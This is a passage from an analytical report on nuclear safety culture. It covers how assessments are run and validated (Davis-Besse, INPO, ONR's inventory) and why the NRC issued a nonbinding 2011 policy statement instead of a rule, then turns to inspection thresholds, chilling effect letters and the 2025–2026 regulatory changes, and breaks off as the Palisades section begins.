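Records can help to tell these apart. More staff were using the programme for employees' concerns, and more were filing condition reports, the forms that record problems at the plant. Some of the reports complained about managers, which it would be hard to coach people into doing. The consultants acknowledged that some of the increase came from inspections the plant was carrying out at the time, so the number of reports alone would have been weak evidence.

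In the interviews, many people, including top executives, also could not distinguish safety culture from a safety conscious work environment, the industry's term for a workplace where employees feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. Rehearsal would probably have removed this confusion. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*, a study done for the NRC, treats a safety conscious work environment as one component of safety culture. Executives who confuse the two can conclude that the culture is sound because people speak up, even if nobody deals with what they report.

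### Watching people and reading documents

The consultants observed more than 50 events, using checklists to look for the same things each time. They watched control-room handovers, planning meetings, a briefing before a heavy lift and the lift itself. Most of the events were meetings, which suited a plant that had been shut for a year but showed the consultants less of the physical work. ONR observes work to find the gap between what procedures describe and what workers actually do. If assessors watch only scheduled events, workers have time to prepare and can follow the procedures more closely than usual.

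Even so, the meetings produced the most revealing evidence in the evaluation. In almost every meeting that included several ranks, the senior people did most of the talking, and their juniors rarely volunteered information, suggested alternatives or challenged an assumption. When the senior managers were absent, people exchanged more information. One regular meeting was more relaxed than the others and more of its time went to safety, but the company cancelled it halfway through the consultants' visit.

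The team also watched staff decide, before refuelling, whether the emergency diesel generators were fit for service. The consultants praised the eventual decision, which was cautious, but the first-line supervisors had hesitated to decide without asking their superiors. Managers may have taught them to hesitate, since senior managers told the consultants that the plant's managers did not know how to make decisions.

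The consultants had read about 30 documents before they arrived, including investigations of the damaged head, organisation charts and the staff appraisal form. They used these to choose which behaviours to examine. Documents are useful for this, but they are often mistaken for proof of what people do. Davis-Besse had a written policy on safety culture, but editing errors made it contradict related documents, and nobody had noticed. Some posters about raising concerns described a scheme that no longer existed.

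Documents are more useful when read alongside other evidence. The plant's work schedule, for instance, left out the work needed to deal with more than 1,400 condition reports. Senior managers believed that staff saw any schedule as pressure to produce, but in the interviews most staff thought a realistic one would be very helpful.

### When the methods disagree

When assessors combine these results, disagreement between methods can be as informative as agreement, which Performance, Safety, and Health Associates treated as confirmation. Averaging the results, or trusting the survey because it has the most numbers behind it, can hide such disagreement. Staff at Davis-Besse said they were free to raise concerns, and the records of condition reports supported them, but the consultants saw people keep quiet in front of senior managers. Most likely, employees would report a faulty valve on a form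 but would not contradict a senior manager in a meeting. A survey question about "raising concerns" would probably have missed the difference.

The methods led to the same finding on another point. Most employees thought the trouble had always been getting problems resolved once they were raised, and the corrective action programme was overwhelmed with reports. The consultants warned that people might stop reporting problems unless the plant got better at resolving them.

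ONR recommends running the survey first, then using low scores to choose questions for interviews and for focus groups of 6 to 12 people. At Davis-Besse the survey ended on 6 February and the interviews started on 10 February, which left little time to follow up the results. The consultants based their questions mainly on what they had learned from the documents.

The consultants listed good signs and areas for improvement under each objective instead of giving the plant a single score. This was fairer and gave managers something to work on. But they described the differences between departments in words such as "significantly lower" without printing the scores, so outsiders couldn't tell how big the gaps were or measure progress against them later. They also stressed that their account was a snapshot and left out any changes after February.

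Reporting back to staff is often the weakest step, because assessors can brief the managers who hired them and consider the job finished. ONR advises companies to share anonymised results with staff, plan improvements with them and then measure again. The need for this was clear at Davis-Besse, where senior managers thought they had accepted responsibility for the damaged reactor head, but many employees disagreed and pointed out that some of those involved had just moved to jobs at other sites.

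The consultants did report findings that must have been unwelcome to FirstEnergy, and that a firm writing only to please its client would have left out. Senior managers at the plant believed that people changed only in response to "rapid, continuous, unexpected behavior" from above. The consultants told them that this approach discouraged staff from speaking up or taking responsibility, and would not work for long.

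### Why plants listen to INPO

FirstEnergy had to commission an evaluation because the NRC would not otherwise let it restart its plant. INPO cannot block a restart, but it assesses every American plant. Camacho describes how it combines continuous monitoring of plants' data with periodic visits to each site. This lets INPO compare a plant with its own past and with the rest of the industry much better than a team that visits once can.

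INPO also rates plants, and a rating of 1 is the best. The ratings are confidential, but people in the industry know them, so an executive whose plant has slipped to a lower rating can expect other companies to know. In July 2026 Holtec International chose Fadi Diya as the new chief nuclear officer for Palisades, a Michigan plant it was preparing to restart. Its *Palisades’ Safety Leadership Team Established in Preparation for the Plant’s Restart* (2026) introduces him partly by noting that the Callaway plant in Missouri "achieved an INPO 1 rating" while he ran Ameren Missouri's nuclear operations.

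INPO's power comes largely from this. The head of a company with a poor plant has to deal with the other chief executives on INPO's board. Diya teaches leadership courses at INPO and serves on a board that accredits training. Plant managers can dismiss a regulator as ignorant of their work more easily than they can dismiss people who do the same job. But evaluators who may one day work for the company they are judging have a reason to be lenient, and because the findings are confidential, outsiders can't check whether they are.

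Insurers and the NRC add to the pressure. A company that ignores INPO's practices may pay more for insurance. Scott Morris, a former NRC official, told Camacho that the agency had delegated some of its authority over training to INPO, "so to speak". INPO's evaluations are legally voluntary, but a utility that refused them would have to explain itself to its insurer, its regulator and its competitors.

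These methods work less well on companies that have never run a reactor. When Camacho reported in April 2026, INPO's programme for suppliers had 11 members, including both established firms such as Westinghouse and newcomers. Only one member was from the federal pilot programme. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five. Oklo, one of the pilot companies, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, thought it was too early to commit because the NRC had not settled how it would oversee very small reactors.

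That July TerraPower, which is building a reactor in Wyoming, became the first advanced reactor company to join INPO as a full member, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). It had already belonged to the supplier programme.

The companies that are waiting have a reasonable case. Most have only designs, so INPO would have no control room to visit, and INPO accepts that it developed its methods around large conventional reactors. But designers have a safety culture too, as the neglected fault in Chernobyl's control rods showed. Morris suspected that newcomers are waiting simply because they have not yet seen INPO save anyone money and regard it as more red tape.

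INPO's judgement is also becoming more important as the NRC's inspectors visit less. In March 2026 the commissioners approved a plan to inspect each plant's corrective action programme only once every three years, with two fewer people on the team. Under NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), the agency will not review its agreement with INPO until after an assessment of these changes, due in December 2028.

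### Who sees the results

INPO's defenders argue that people at plants are franker when the findings stay private. They may be right about managers, who have a company's reputation to protect. But people who argue for secrecy tend to treat protecting the company and protecting the employee who speaks as the same thing, when an assessor can withhold every name and still publish the findings.

Staff at Davis-Besse were frank enough to make its evaluation highly critical, even with the plant's restart in doubt. The NRC's employees were also frank when the agency surveyed them. Only 61 per cent thought they could take the truth to their superiors without fear of reprisal, according to agency figures reproduced by the Union of Concerned Scientists. They gave these answers in a survey whose results become public, so secrecy cannot be essential to getting honest answers from staff.

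When a secret assessment correctly recommends a repair and the company does nothing, employees, neighbours and state officials can't press for the repair because they don't know that anyone has recommended it.

### Do the scores track safety?

Assessing safety culture is worthwhile only if plants that are assessed well are also safer. The most thorough recent test came from Britain, where ONR commissioned academics at the University of Manchester to build its inventory because it doubted the existing surveys. *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory*, by Siegl, Clarke and colleagues, describes how they built it.

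The researchers started with published models and ten expert interviews, then interviewed people in the industry about what safety culture meant at work. They asked 14 employees and contractors to think aloud while filling in a draft survey. Participants kept saying that their answers about "leaders" depended on which leaders were meant, so the researchers split the questions between senior leaders and line managers. The draft had 90 statements, which they cut to 68 after a trial with 952 people. The version they tested in April 2023 drew 3,480 responses from 15 of the 17 organisations that run Britain's licensed sites, and they then reduced it to 60 statements.

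The final survey covers six areas: senior leadership, line management, accountability, challenge, reporting, and "immersion" (how valued and involved people feel). The researchers tested it in two ways, first by comparing people's safety culture scores with their opinions of their organisation's safety performance. The six areas accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in those opinions, but only 17 per cent of the variation in how people rated their own safety performance. This is weak evidence, because a contented employee is likely to rate both the culture and the safety record higher than a resentful one would.

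In the other test, 67 ONR inspectors used 11 indicators to rate the safety performance of the organisations they inspected. Organisations rated above average scored significantly higher than the rest in all six areas of the survey. When the researchers divided the organisations into three groups, the best differed from the middle group only in senior leadership, accountability and reporting. This is much better evidence, because the ratings and the survey answers came from different people in different positions.

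But inspectors can be wrong. Before 2002 the NRC's inspectors thought well of Davis-Besse, and a survey that agreed with them would also have been wrong. A more convincing test would be whether low scores come before trouble. The researchers considered using accident and incident data but decided against it, because serious events are rare and organisations count the smaller ones differently. A plant with a good reporting culture also records more incidents than one where people keep quiet, so its record can look worse. These are sound reasons, but as a result nobody has yet shown that the inventory can predict an accident or a near miss.

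Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, looked for the same link in American nuclear plants. Two of them worked for the NRC and one for INPO. Nick Shaw, the ONR inspector who led the British project for the regulator, counts their study among the research showing that culture matters to safety. But Shaw (2023), in *Development of a safety culture model and measure*, warns that some earlier attempts to measure safety culture in the nuclear industry may not measure what they claim to.

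EFCOG, an association of contractors that work for the US Department of Energy, describes a comparison of one contractor's survey results with its performance data. Some of the correlations were statistically significant, but the analysts could only speculate about the causes. Culture might improve performance, or good results might make people think well of their workplace. A single round of data can't distinguish between these explanations.

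Even if the overall score proves little, some of the answers are useful. In the British survey, people were fairly confident that they could report a problem safely (an average of 3.81 out of 5) but less confident that anybody would act on it (3.44). Employees at Davis-Besse had told the consultants much the same thing twenty years earlier. A company with the same pattern in its results would do better to look at its repair backlog than to run another campaign urging people to speak up.

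The highest scores deserve more suspicion. Challenge, which includes readiness to stop and question anything unsafe, averaged 4.40, and the best and middling organisations scored about the same on it. British workers may really be that ready to object, but the meetings at Davis-Besse suggest that people may overestimate how readily they would contradict a superior. An assessor would learn more by watching them in a meeting.

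ONR launched the inventory as an online tool in June 2025. ONR's *Improving nuclear safety culture with the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* (2026) reports that over half of Britain's licensed nuclear sites adopted it within a year, along with several suppliers. A government review of nuclear regulation has recommended that company boards assess and manage safety culture, and names the inventory as a way to do so. ONR does not set a target score or treat the results as a regulatory judgement. Companies can therefore easily ignore a bad result, but managers also have less reason to coach staff on their answers. If ONR made a minimum score a condition of running a plant, scores would probably rise whether or not the plants became safer.

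## A policy statement instead of a rule: the NRC's choice

The NRC has asked companies to have a good safety culture, or part of one, in policy statements issued in 1989, 1996 and 2011, but it has never required one. Each statement followed trouble that the NRC's enforceable rules had failed to prevent.

### What a rule can do that a policy statement can't

US agencies make regulations, also called rules, under the Administrative Procedure Act. An agency usually publishes a draft, takes public comments and then publishes a final text, which has the force of law. A company that breaks an NRC rule can face a fine, an order or the loss of its licence. The law firm Morgan Lewis counts 71 "escalated" enforcement actions, the NRC's term for the more serious ones, against companies and individuals in 2025. None can have been for poor safety culture itself, because no rule forbids it.

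An agency uses a policy statement to tell the public what it expects and to guide its own staff. Some people who commented on a draft of the 2011 statement had taken it for a rule, so the NRC explained in 2010 that policy statements "cannot be considered binding upon, or enforceable against" the companies it licenses.

A fictional case in the NRC's training booklet on the 2011 policy illustrates the gap. Managers at a nuclear plant offer bonuses for keeping shutdowns on schedule. A supervisor signs off a job without an independent check, because waiting for a qualified worker would delay the restart and might cost the team its bonus. The procedure recommends the check but doesn't require it. Skipping the check becomes normal for several years, until a breaker that workers replaced during one of the shutdowns fails and the reactor trips. One cooling pump has lost power and another is awaiting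 a repair that managers postponed to save time, so the plant has to rely on its emergency systems.

Before the breaker failed, an inspector would have had little to cite. The bonuses were apparently legal, and the check was not required. The 2011 policy covers this kind of case, and when the NRC issued it, the agency warned that bonuses "could work against making a safe decision". But the agency can only point out the problem to the company.

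### Sleeping operators and punished whistleblowers

The NRC issued its 1989 statement on the conduct of plant operations in response to the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom, the plant it had shut down two years earlier. The statement told managers and licensed operators at every plant to conduct themselves professionally. It described safety culture as "the necessary full attention to safety matters" and as people's "personal dedication and accountability", according to an NRC page that Kearney (2011) reposted. INSAG had used the second phrase in its first attempt at a definition, in 1988. The NRC therefore adopted the idea within about a year, while it was still mainly about the character of individuals.

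In 1996, after whistleblowers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut suffered retaliation, the NRC issued a statement on the freedom to raise safety concerns. This one covered all NRC licensees and their contractors and subcontractors. The NRC expected them to maintain a safety conscious work environment, where employees could take a concern to the agency as freely as to their own managers.

By then a binding federal rule, 10 CFR 50.7, already protected whistleblowers. It bars a company from dismissing or otherwise discriminating against an employee for protected acts such as reporting a possible violation to the employer or the NRC, refusing to take part in an unlawful practice, or testifying. The NRC can fine a company that breaks the rule, or suspend or revoke its licence. The employee can ask the Department of Labor for remedies such as reinstatement and back pay. Similar sections apply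 to other kinds of licence.

The rule and the policy statements are easy to confuse because both concern people who speak up, but they cover different situations.

| What happens at the plant | Under 10 CFR 50.7 | Under the policy statements |
|---|---|---|
| A manager dismisses an engineer for telling the NRC about a fault. | This is a violation. The NRC can fine the company, and the engineer can seek reinstatement. | It is also contrary to what the NRC expects. |
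| Junior staff keep quiet in meetings because senior managers do all the talking. | There is no violation, because nobody has suffered at work for speaking up. | It is contrary to what the NRC expects, but the agency can't fine anyone. |
| Managers thank people for reporting faults and then leave the faults alone. | There is no violation, although a separate rule requires companies to correct faults that affect safety equipment. | It is contrary to what the NRC expects, but the agency can't fine anyone. |

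To use 10 CFR 50.7, the NRC needs a particular person, a protected act and a penalty imposed because of that act. This makes the rule enforceable, but the NRC cannot use it against a plant where people are too frightened to report anything. Consultants saw something close to this at Davis-Besse in 2003.

### From Davis-Besse to a wider policy

After workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, GAO urged the NRC to find a way to assess safety culture, and the agency refused in 2004. *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry* (Alexander, 2004), an MIT thesis completed at the NRC that summer, attributes such refusals to the view that a regulator's job is to check that companies meet safety requirements, and not to intervene in management decisions until a serious incident has happened or is imminent.

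The NRC's history made this position awkward. Alexander quotes the NRC's investigation of Three Mile Island, which found that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were "not hardware problems, they are management problems". A policy paper from the Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had also suggested that the regulator might be best placed to guide a struggling plant towards a better culture.

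Alexander thought that a regulator that wanted to be more active should concentrate on attributes that show up in a plant's performance. The NRC did roughly this in 2006, when it revised its inspections so that inspectors could identify a cultural weakness as the cause of another failure.

Security problems put pressure on the NRC to go further. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered plants to tighten their defences, and it later found several violations that it traced partly to poor safety culture. In the most visible case, security officers at a nuclear plant were sleeping in a "ready room" during their shift. In February 2008 the commissioners told their staff to extend the policy to security and to every licensee. They also asked whether the NRC needed to strengthen safety culture at reactors and how it could draw more attention to the subject among users of radioactive materials,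 such as hospitals and industrial radiographers.

The staff answered in May 2009 that the oversight of safety culture at reactors was already stronger and working well. A new policy would therefore mainly benefit the other licensees, although the NRC has least influence over many of them. States that have signed agreements with the NRC regulate their own users of radioactive materials. The agency can require those states to keep their regulations compatible with its own, but it cannot require them to adopt a policy statement.

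Choosing a policy statement over a rule did not save the NRC much time. The agency published two drafts, received 76 comments and held several public meetings, much as it would have for a rule. In The Day's *NRC to adopt safety culture policy*, the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, described the draft, which had been in development for three years, as a guide to expectations and not an enforceable regulation. The commissioners approved it on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident at Fukushima began, and it took effect on 14 June.

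The NRC said little about why it had not written a rule. It noted that it could still write one, but thought that a policy statement was "at this time" a more effective way to engage the people it regulates.

### What the 2011 statement asks

The NRC expects organisations and individuals to "establish and maintain a positive safety culture" that matches the safety and security significance of their work and the complexity of their organisation. The policy applies to every company that holds or is applying for an NRC licence or similar approval, and to suppliers of components that matter for safety. Commenters asked how it could apply to suppliers outside the NRC's jurisdiction. The agency replied that these suppliers should have a good safety culture for the same reasons as everyone else. It could easily take this position because the policy was not meant to bind them.

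In the statement, the NRC lists the nine traits it had drawn up with the industry and asks organisations to foster them. It sets no deadline and does not ask for a plan or a report. It says it may treat a company's performance as a sign of cultural problems, but that it "will not monitor or trend values", which it leaves to each organisation. As first steps, it suggested that companies look for unstated goals that compete with safety and check their bonus schemes and training. According to the NRC's history of the policy, the commissioners then told their staff to educate companies and help them apply it "as they deem appropriate".

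A company faces no direct consequences for ignoring the policy statement. A reactor operator may still be affected, because NRC inspectors look for cultural causes when they find something wrong, and poor performance brings more inspections. A small radiography firm would probably hear no more about the policy unless it broke a rule.

### Should the NRC have made it a rule?

In 2014 one critic, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, wrote that because the NRC does not require the traits, a plant with none of them is as acceptable to the agency as a plant with all nine. This is a fair account of the policy's legal effect. A published expectation is also unlikely to change the companies that most need it, those that neglect safety under financial pressure. Under a rule, inspectors could have cited a company for its habits before those habits caused damage.

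Lochbaum also questioned the NRC's own safety culture. He used a freedom of information request to obtain a report by a focus group at the agency's regional office in Texas. Staff said that after they went to a senior manager about their supervisor, the supervisor found out and confronted them. One described an unwritten policy that "you will not — not concur", meaning that nobody should refuse to approve a document. Another called a failed formal dissent "a black mark".

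This evidence comes from one office and from participants in a discussion group, so it doesn't show how common such treatment was. But it weakens the case for a rule, because if the NRC's staff were afraid to disagree with their managers, the agency was poorly placed to fine other organisations for the same fault.

The best argument against a rule is that safety culture is hard to measure. To impose a fine, the NRC needs a violation that two inspectors would describe the same way and that it can prove if the company contests it. One of the nine traits, "Trust and respect permeate the organization", would not meet that test. INSAG set no pass mark for its questions, and Alexander notes that the IAEA's later guidelines told review teams to avoid "grading, rating, or comparison". She also describes research by Weil and Apostolakis, who used root-cause analyses of real incidents to reduce a list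 of 20 organisational factors to the six most important. They dropped safety culture because it was too general and kept more specific factors, such as communication and problem identification.

There is also little evidence that culture scores predict accidents. Before imposing new requirements on existing reactors, the NRC generally has to show that the gain in safety justifies the cost, so the weak evidence would have been a serious obstacle to a rule. The agency did not give this as a reason for choosing a policy statement in 2011.

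Opponents of a rule also expect it to create paperwork, because companies would produce whatever an inspector will ask to see, such as training certificates and minutes of safety meetings. The rule could then have become a substitute for safety, as the commission on Three Mile Island thought earlier regulations had.

The worry about intruding on management is less convincing. If the NRC told a company how its managers should behave, the company could blame the agency when something went wrong, blurring the company's legal responsibility for safety. But the NRC already regulates management by examining control-room operators, requiring quality assurance programmes and forbidding managers to punish whistleblowers. It could regulate some aspects of safety culture without running the plant.

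Most of these objections apply to a rule requiring a good safety culture, and are weaker against a rule that would require companies to have outsiders assess their culture regularly, publish the results with names removed and report what they did in response. An inspector could check whether a company had done these things without judging anyone's values. The IAEA's 2016 standard already requires senior managers to commission regular assessments, and the NRC itself required yearly outside assessments as a condition of restarting the Davis-Besse plant in 2004.

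A rule of this kind would still produce paperwork, and a company could hire friendly assessors. American plants already undergo INPO's evaluations, so the main gain would be letting the public see the results. Such a rule still seems better than a rule against poor culture or a statement that companies are free to ignore. The NRC did not explain in 2011 why it had not proposed one.

### The policy under Executive Order 14300

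President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), on 23 May 2025. It requires the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance documents, with proposed rules due within nine months and final rules within 18. It also required the agency to revise its Reactor Oversight Process to reduce "unnecessary burdens", and the NRC (2026) approved a leaner version of the process in March 2026.

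The order does not mention the safety culture policy or the rule that protects whistleblowers. A policy statement is not a regulation, but it might well count as guidance, so the order could cover it. The 2011 statement still appears to be in place in late 2026, and the NRC does not seem to have announced any plan to withdraw it. The statement was on the agency's website in May, and the homepage menu listed a page on safety culture in early November.

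The binding rules around it are changing much faster. In a letter to the NRC's chairman, published on 18 September, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents under revision (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a single 553-page proposal. Another proposal, which Hale (2026) summarised that September in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, would reduce routine reporting and change how the NRC imposes new requirements on existing plants. None of the ten changes on the agency's summary list is to safety culture or employee protection, though the full proposals could still affect them.

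The NRC will not finish by the 18-month deadline of 23 November 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, gave February 2027 as the date for the final rules on radiation protection and environmental reviews. The agency has completed some parts, including new rules for contested licensing hearings, which it published on 3 November, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*.

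The order may affect the policy most by changing the NRC's own priorities. The 2011 statement covers organisations "performing or overseeing" regulated activities, which would include the regulator, and it defines safety culture as putting safety ahead of competing goals. A section of the order headed "Reforming the NRC's Culture" tells the agency to consider, in addition to safety, the benefits of more nuclear power to the economy and national security. The order also criticises the NRC for guarding against "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost.

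Supporters of the order can point out that it keeps reactor safety in the NRC's mission, that Congress asked in 2024 for regulation that doesn't unnecessarily limit nuclear power, and that other energy sources also have risks. Those are reasonable grounds for changing particular rules, but they also give the agency's staff a second goal to weigh against safety, and the policy's traits are meant for that situation.

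In March 2026 Nieh, the chairman, also committed the NRC to the principles of an INPO document on building a culture of continuous improvement, according to a Mondaq account of the agency's annual conference. A better test of the agency's culture would be how it treats employees who object to the new rules. *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the agency had recently overhauled its Differing Views Program, which handles staff dissent. Kaptur and Murray asked for every formal dissent that employees had filed over the changes, with the managers' replies. They also asked what would make the NRC restore a requirement it had dropped.

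The policy's weak legal status means it costs companies nothing, so they have little reason to lobby against it. But it also means the NRC could withdraw the policy by publishing a notice, whereas to repeal 50.7 it would normally have to propose the change, take comments and give reasons that could survive a challenge in court.

A nonbinding policy also depends on staff to explain it to companies and notice when they neglect it. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the NRC is losing people faster than usual and that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks".

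## Acting on a finding: inspections, escalation and chilling effect letters

The NRC cannot fine a company for ignoring the agency's safety culture policy, but the policy carries more weight at power reactors than elsewhere because NRC inspectors work there all year. When they find something wrong, they record the kind of behaviour that caused it. If enough of these records show the same kind of behaviour, the NRC asks the company what it is doing about it. If employees are afraid to raise concerns, the agency can write to the company and demand a plan. In 2026 the NRC simplified the records, set a higher threshold for making them and cut the hours that inspectors spend at each plant.

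### How a finding gets its colour

The Reactor Oversight Process covers seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones. They include emergency planning, workers' exposure to radiation and the systems that respond to an accident.

An inspector might find that a worker skipped a step after a test and left a valve shut, so that an emergency pump would not have worked for two days. The inspector decides whether the company could reasonably have prevented this, and then whether the fault is more than minor. If so, the inspector records it as a finding in a report that is normally public. The company must also correct minor faults, but inspectors leave them out of the report.

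Staff then rate the finding's significance. Under the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), an inspection manual chapter that took effect on 14 May, green means very low significance, white low, yellow moderate and red high. For a safety system, the rating depends largely on how much the fault raised the chance of core damage. This finding would probably be green, because the pump was out of action only briefly and the plant presumably had another. Worse ratings are rare, with 84 findings above green at all American plants in the ten years to 2024, according to the NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025).

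The NRC uses these ratings, along with its ratings of the figures that companies report, to place each plant in one of five columns of a table called the Action Matrix, which determines how the agency responds.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does | What happens about safety culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing worse than green | Routine inspections | Nothing extra |
| 2 | One or more white results | A further inspection of how the company explained and fixed the problem | Nothing extra |
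| 3 | One yellow result | A larger inspection, and a meeting between senior managers and the head of the NRC's regional office | The company should work out whether its culture contributed. If it misses a cultural cause, the NRC may request an independent assessment. |
| 4 | Two or more yellow results, or one red | A much deeper inspection and a letter recording what the company has promised to do. The NRC may also issue orders. | The NRC expects the company to have outsiders assess its culture, and makes or validates an assessment itself. |
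| 5 | The NRC has lost confidence that the company can protect the public | An order to shut down | The same as in column 4 |

Under the manual, an outside assessment is expected but not legally required, even in column 4. In practice, a company with a red finding could hardly refuse, because the NRC can widen its inspection or issue an order. The NRC also distinguishes an independent assessment from a third-party one. The company's own staff can carry out an independent assessment if they come from another site and have no responsibility for the area they are judging. A third-party team must come from outside the company.

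In January 2026 the commissioners changed how white results count. Three of them in the same performance area used to move a plant to column 3, but now a plant can have any number and stay in column 2. A white finding no longer counts if the company discovered the fault itself, which the staff roughly estimated had happened in about a fifth of cases. The staff wanted to reward companies for looking for faults, which is a good aim. But the column 3 inspection was the one in which the NRC checked for itself whether poor safety culture had contributed, and the staff acknowledged that plants with several white findings would no longer get it. They pointed out that no plant had reached column 3 this way since 2015 and that inspectors could look at the work environment separately.

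### What caused it: from 23 labels to three

Inspectors also label a finding with its cause. Until 2026 they chose from 23 "cross-cutting" aspects, meaning behaviours that can cause trouble in any of the seven cornerstones. The aspects, which included conservative bias and avoiding complacency, came from the vocabulary that the NRC and the industry had agreed on. Fourteen were in the area of human performance, six in problem identification and resolution, and three in the safety conscious work environment. Inspectors would have put the skipped step under human performance, as a failure to follow procedure.

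NRC staff told the commissioners in 2025 that choosing the aspect took too much effort. Many events have several causes, so the choice was often subjective, and inspectors and companies spent more time on it when a plant was close to a threshold. The staff considered abolishing the programme, which some companies and inspectors thought added nothing. They recommended keeping it, because no other part of the Reactor Oversight Process tracks safety culture, but labelling findings only by the three areas. The commissioners agreed on 26 January 2026 and told the staff either to reconsider how many findings it should take to raise a concern or to propose another objective test.

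One of the staff's arguments for the change is weak. Since 2015, plants had crossed the threshold for an area 12 times and that for a single aspect six times, which the staff took to suggest that areas were the stronger indicator of cultural problems. But plants might have crossed the area threshold more often simply because the NRC had set it at a level that was easier to reach.

The new labels will save time and reduce arguments, but they give a company much less information, since "human performance" covers a tired worker, a vague procedure and a rushed manager. The staff accepted that companies might have to spend more effort finding the cause themselves. They also considered labelling findings by the ten safety culture traits, but rejected this because it would have saved almost no time. Inspectors can still consult the list of aspects when they choose an area.

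### How findings add up to a theme

The NRC counts the labels twice a year, over the 12 months ending in June and in December, combining all the reactors at a site. A site has a cross-cutting theme if at least 20 findings fall under human performance, or at least 12 under problem identification and resolution. If the same theme appears in three consecutive assessments, the regional office opens a cross-cutting issue, a formal notice that the NRC is concerned.

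Take an invented plant where inspectors recorded eight human performance findings in the second half of 2026 and then carried on as follows.

| Half-year | New findings | Total for 12 months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2027 | 9 | 17 | No theme |
| July to December 2027 | 11 | 20 | A theme, in the NRC's letter of about March 2028 |
| January to June 2028 | 10 | 21 | The theme again, in about September 2028 |
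| July to December 2028 | 12 | 22 | A cross-cutting issue, in about March 2029 |
| January to June 2029 | 10 | 22 | The issue continues, in about September 2029 |

The NRC would not normally consider asking for a safety culture assessment, usually an independent one, until the last of these letters, more than two and a half years after the beginning of 2027. It could also ask the company for a written reply or a public explanation. If the issue persisted, senior NRC officials might go to the company's board of directors. The plant could stay in column 1 throughout, with only routine inspections, because themes do not count towards the Action Matrix and all of these findings could be green.

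The regional office can also close an issue fairly easily. If inspectors had recorded eight findings in the first half of 2029 instead of ten, the total would have been 20. That is still enough for a theme, but the office could close the issue because 20 is fewer than the 22 that opened it.

In 2015 the NRC raised the number of findings needed for a theme based on a single aspect from four to six, and began to require three assessments in a row before opening an issue. From then until mid-2025 it opened only two cross-cutting issues nationwide. The staff calculated that the old threshold of four would have produced 89 themes over the same period, half of them lasting only one assessment, and concluded that companies were correcting themselves without the NRC's help. Some inspectors thought the thresholds were too high. The figures are consistent with both views, because a theme may disappear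 quickly if the company fixes the problem or if inspectors happen to see fewer faults that year.

The threshold of six has not applied since May 2026, because inspectors no longer assign aspects. A plant with seven findings in a year that all came from ignoring procedures would previously have had a theme, but it would now need 13 more human performance findings of any kind to have one.

The staff's best reason for keeping the programme was an NRC review that compared themes with later performance. Plants with a theme were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of column 1. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an accident precursor (an event or fault that noticeably raised the risk of core damage) within the next year. The British and American surveys lack this kind of evidence, in which the warning came before the trouble.

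The review does not quite show that the labels detect culture. A plant where inspectors write up many faults is more likely to have a serious one, however those faults are labelled, and inspectors' findings also help to decide a plant's column. The result on precursors is harder to dismiss, because the NRC identifies those in a separate programme. Even so, counting all of a plant's findings, regardless of cause, might have produced much the same pattern.

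### Fear needs only one finding

The rules are stricter for the safety conscious work environment, where the NRC looks back over 18 months instead of 12. A single finding is enough for a theme if the problem affected more than one person, and so is a chilling effect letter or a serious enforcement case over discrimination against an employee who raised a concern. The NRC gives the company more time to recover, because trust takes time to rebuild, and opens a cross-cutting issue only at the fourth consecutive assessment. The NRC's regional office can hold off even then if it thinks the company has made enough progress.

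The NRC sends a chilling effect letter when it concludes that employees at all or part of a site hesitate to raise safety concerns for fear of retaliation. It doesn't have to prove that a manager has punished anybody, so the letter partly fills the gap between the rule against retaliation and the policy statement. The company has to reply with a plan to improve the work environment, and the NRC follows up. The letter does not impose a fine, but it is public, so the company's employees can see that the NRC believes them.

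Inspectors can gather evidence from interviews, from the plant's own records of employees' concerns and from allegations, which are reports of possible wrongdoing or safety problems made to the NRC. NRC staff look for trends in allegations that suggest employees have lost confidence in the company's own scheme for handling concerns. The count alone is ambiguous, because more allegations may mean more faults, less trust in the company or more trust in the NRC, and staff at a plant with no allegations may be content or afraid to report problems. Comparisons over time are also difficult if the workforce has changed, as at a plant that closed and then hired staff to reopen.

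A well-known precedent is the letter the NRC sent in March 2016 to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal utility that owns the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. The agency had concluded that the plant's operations department, whose staff run the reactors, had a chilled work environment. A plant can lose its safety protection within minutes if control-room operators are afraid to object.

### Palisades, 2026

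The Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan closed in 2022. Holtec International bought it to dismantle it, then decided to restart it. No American company has restarted a plant that had entered decommissioning, and Holtec had never operated a reactor. Holtec has received about $2.2 billion in government support and has a contract to begin supplying electricity in March 2027, according to UA.News' *US regulator warns Holtec over problems at Palisades nuclear plant*, which summarizes a report by the technology site Ars Technica.

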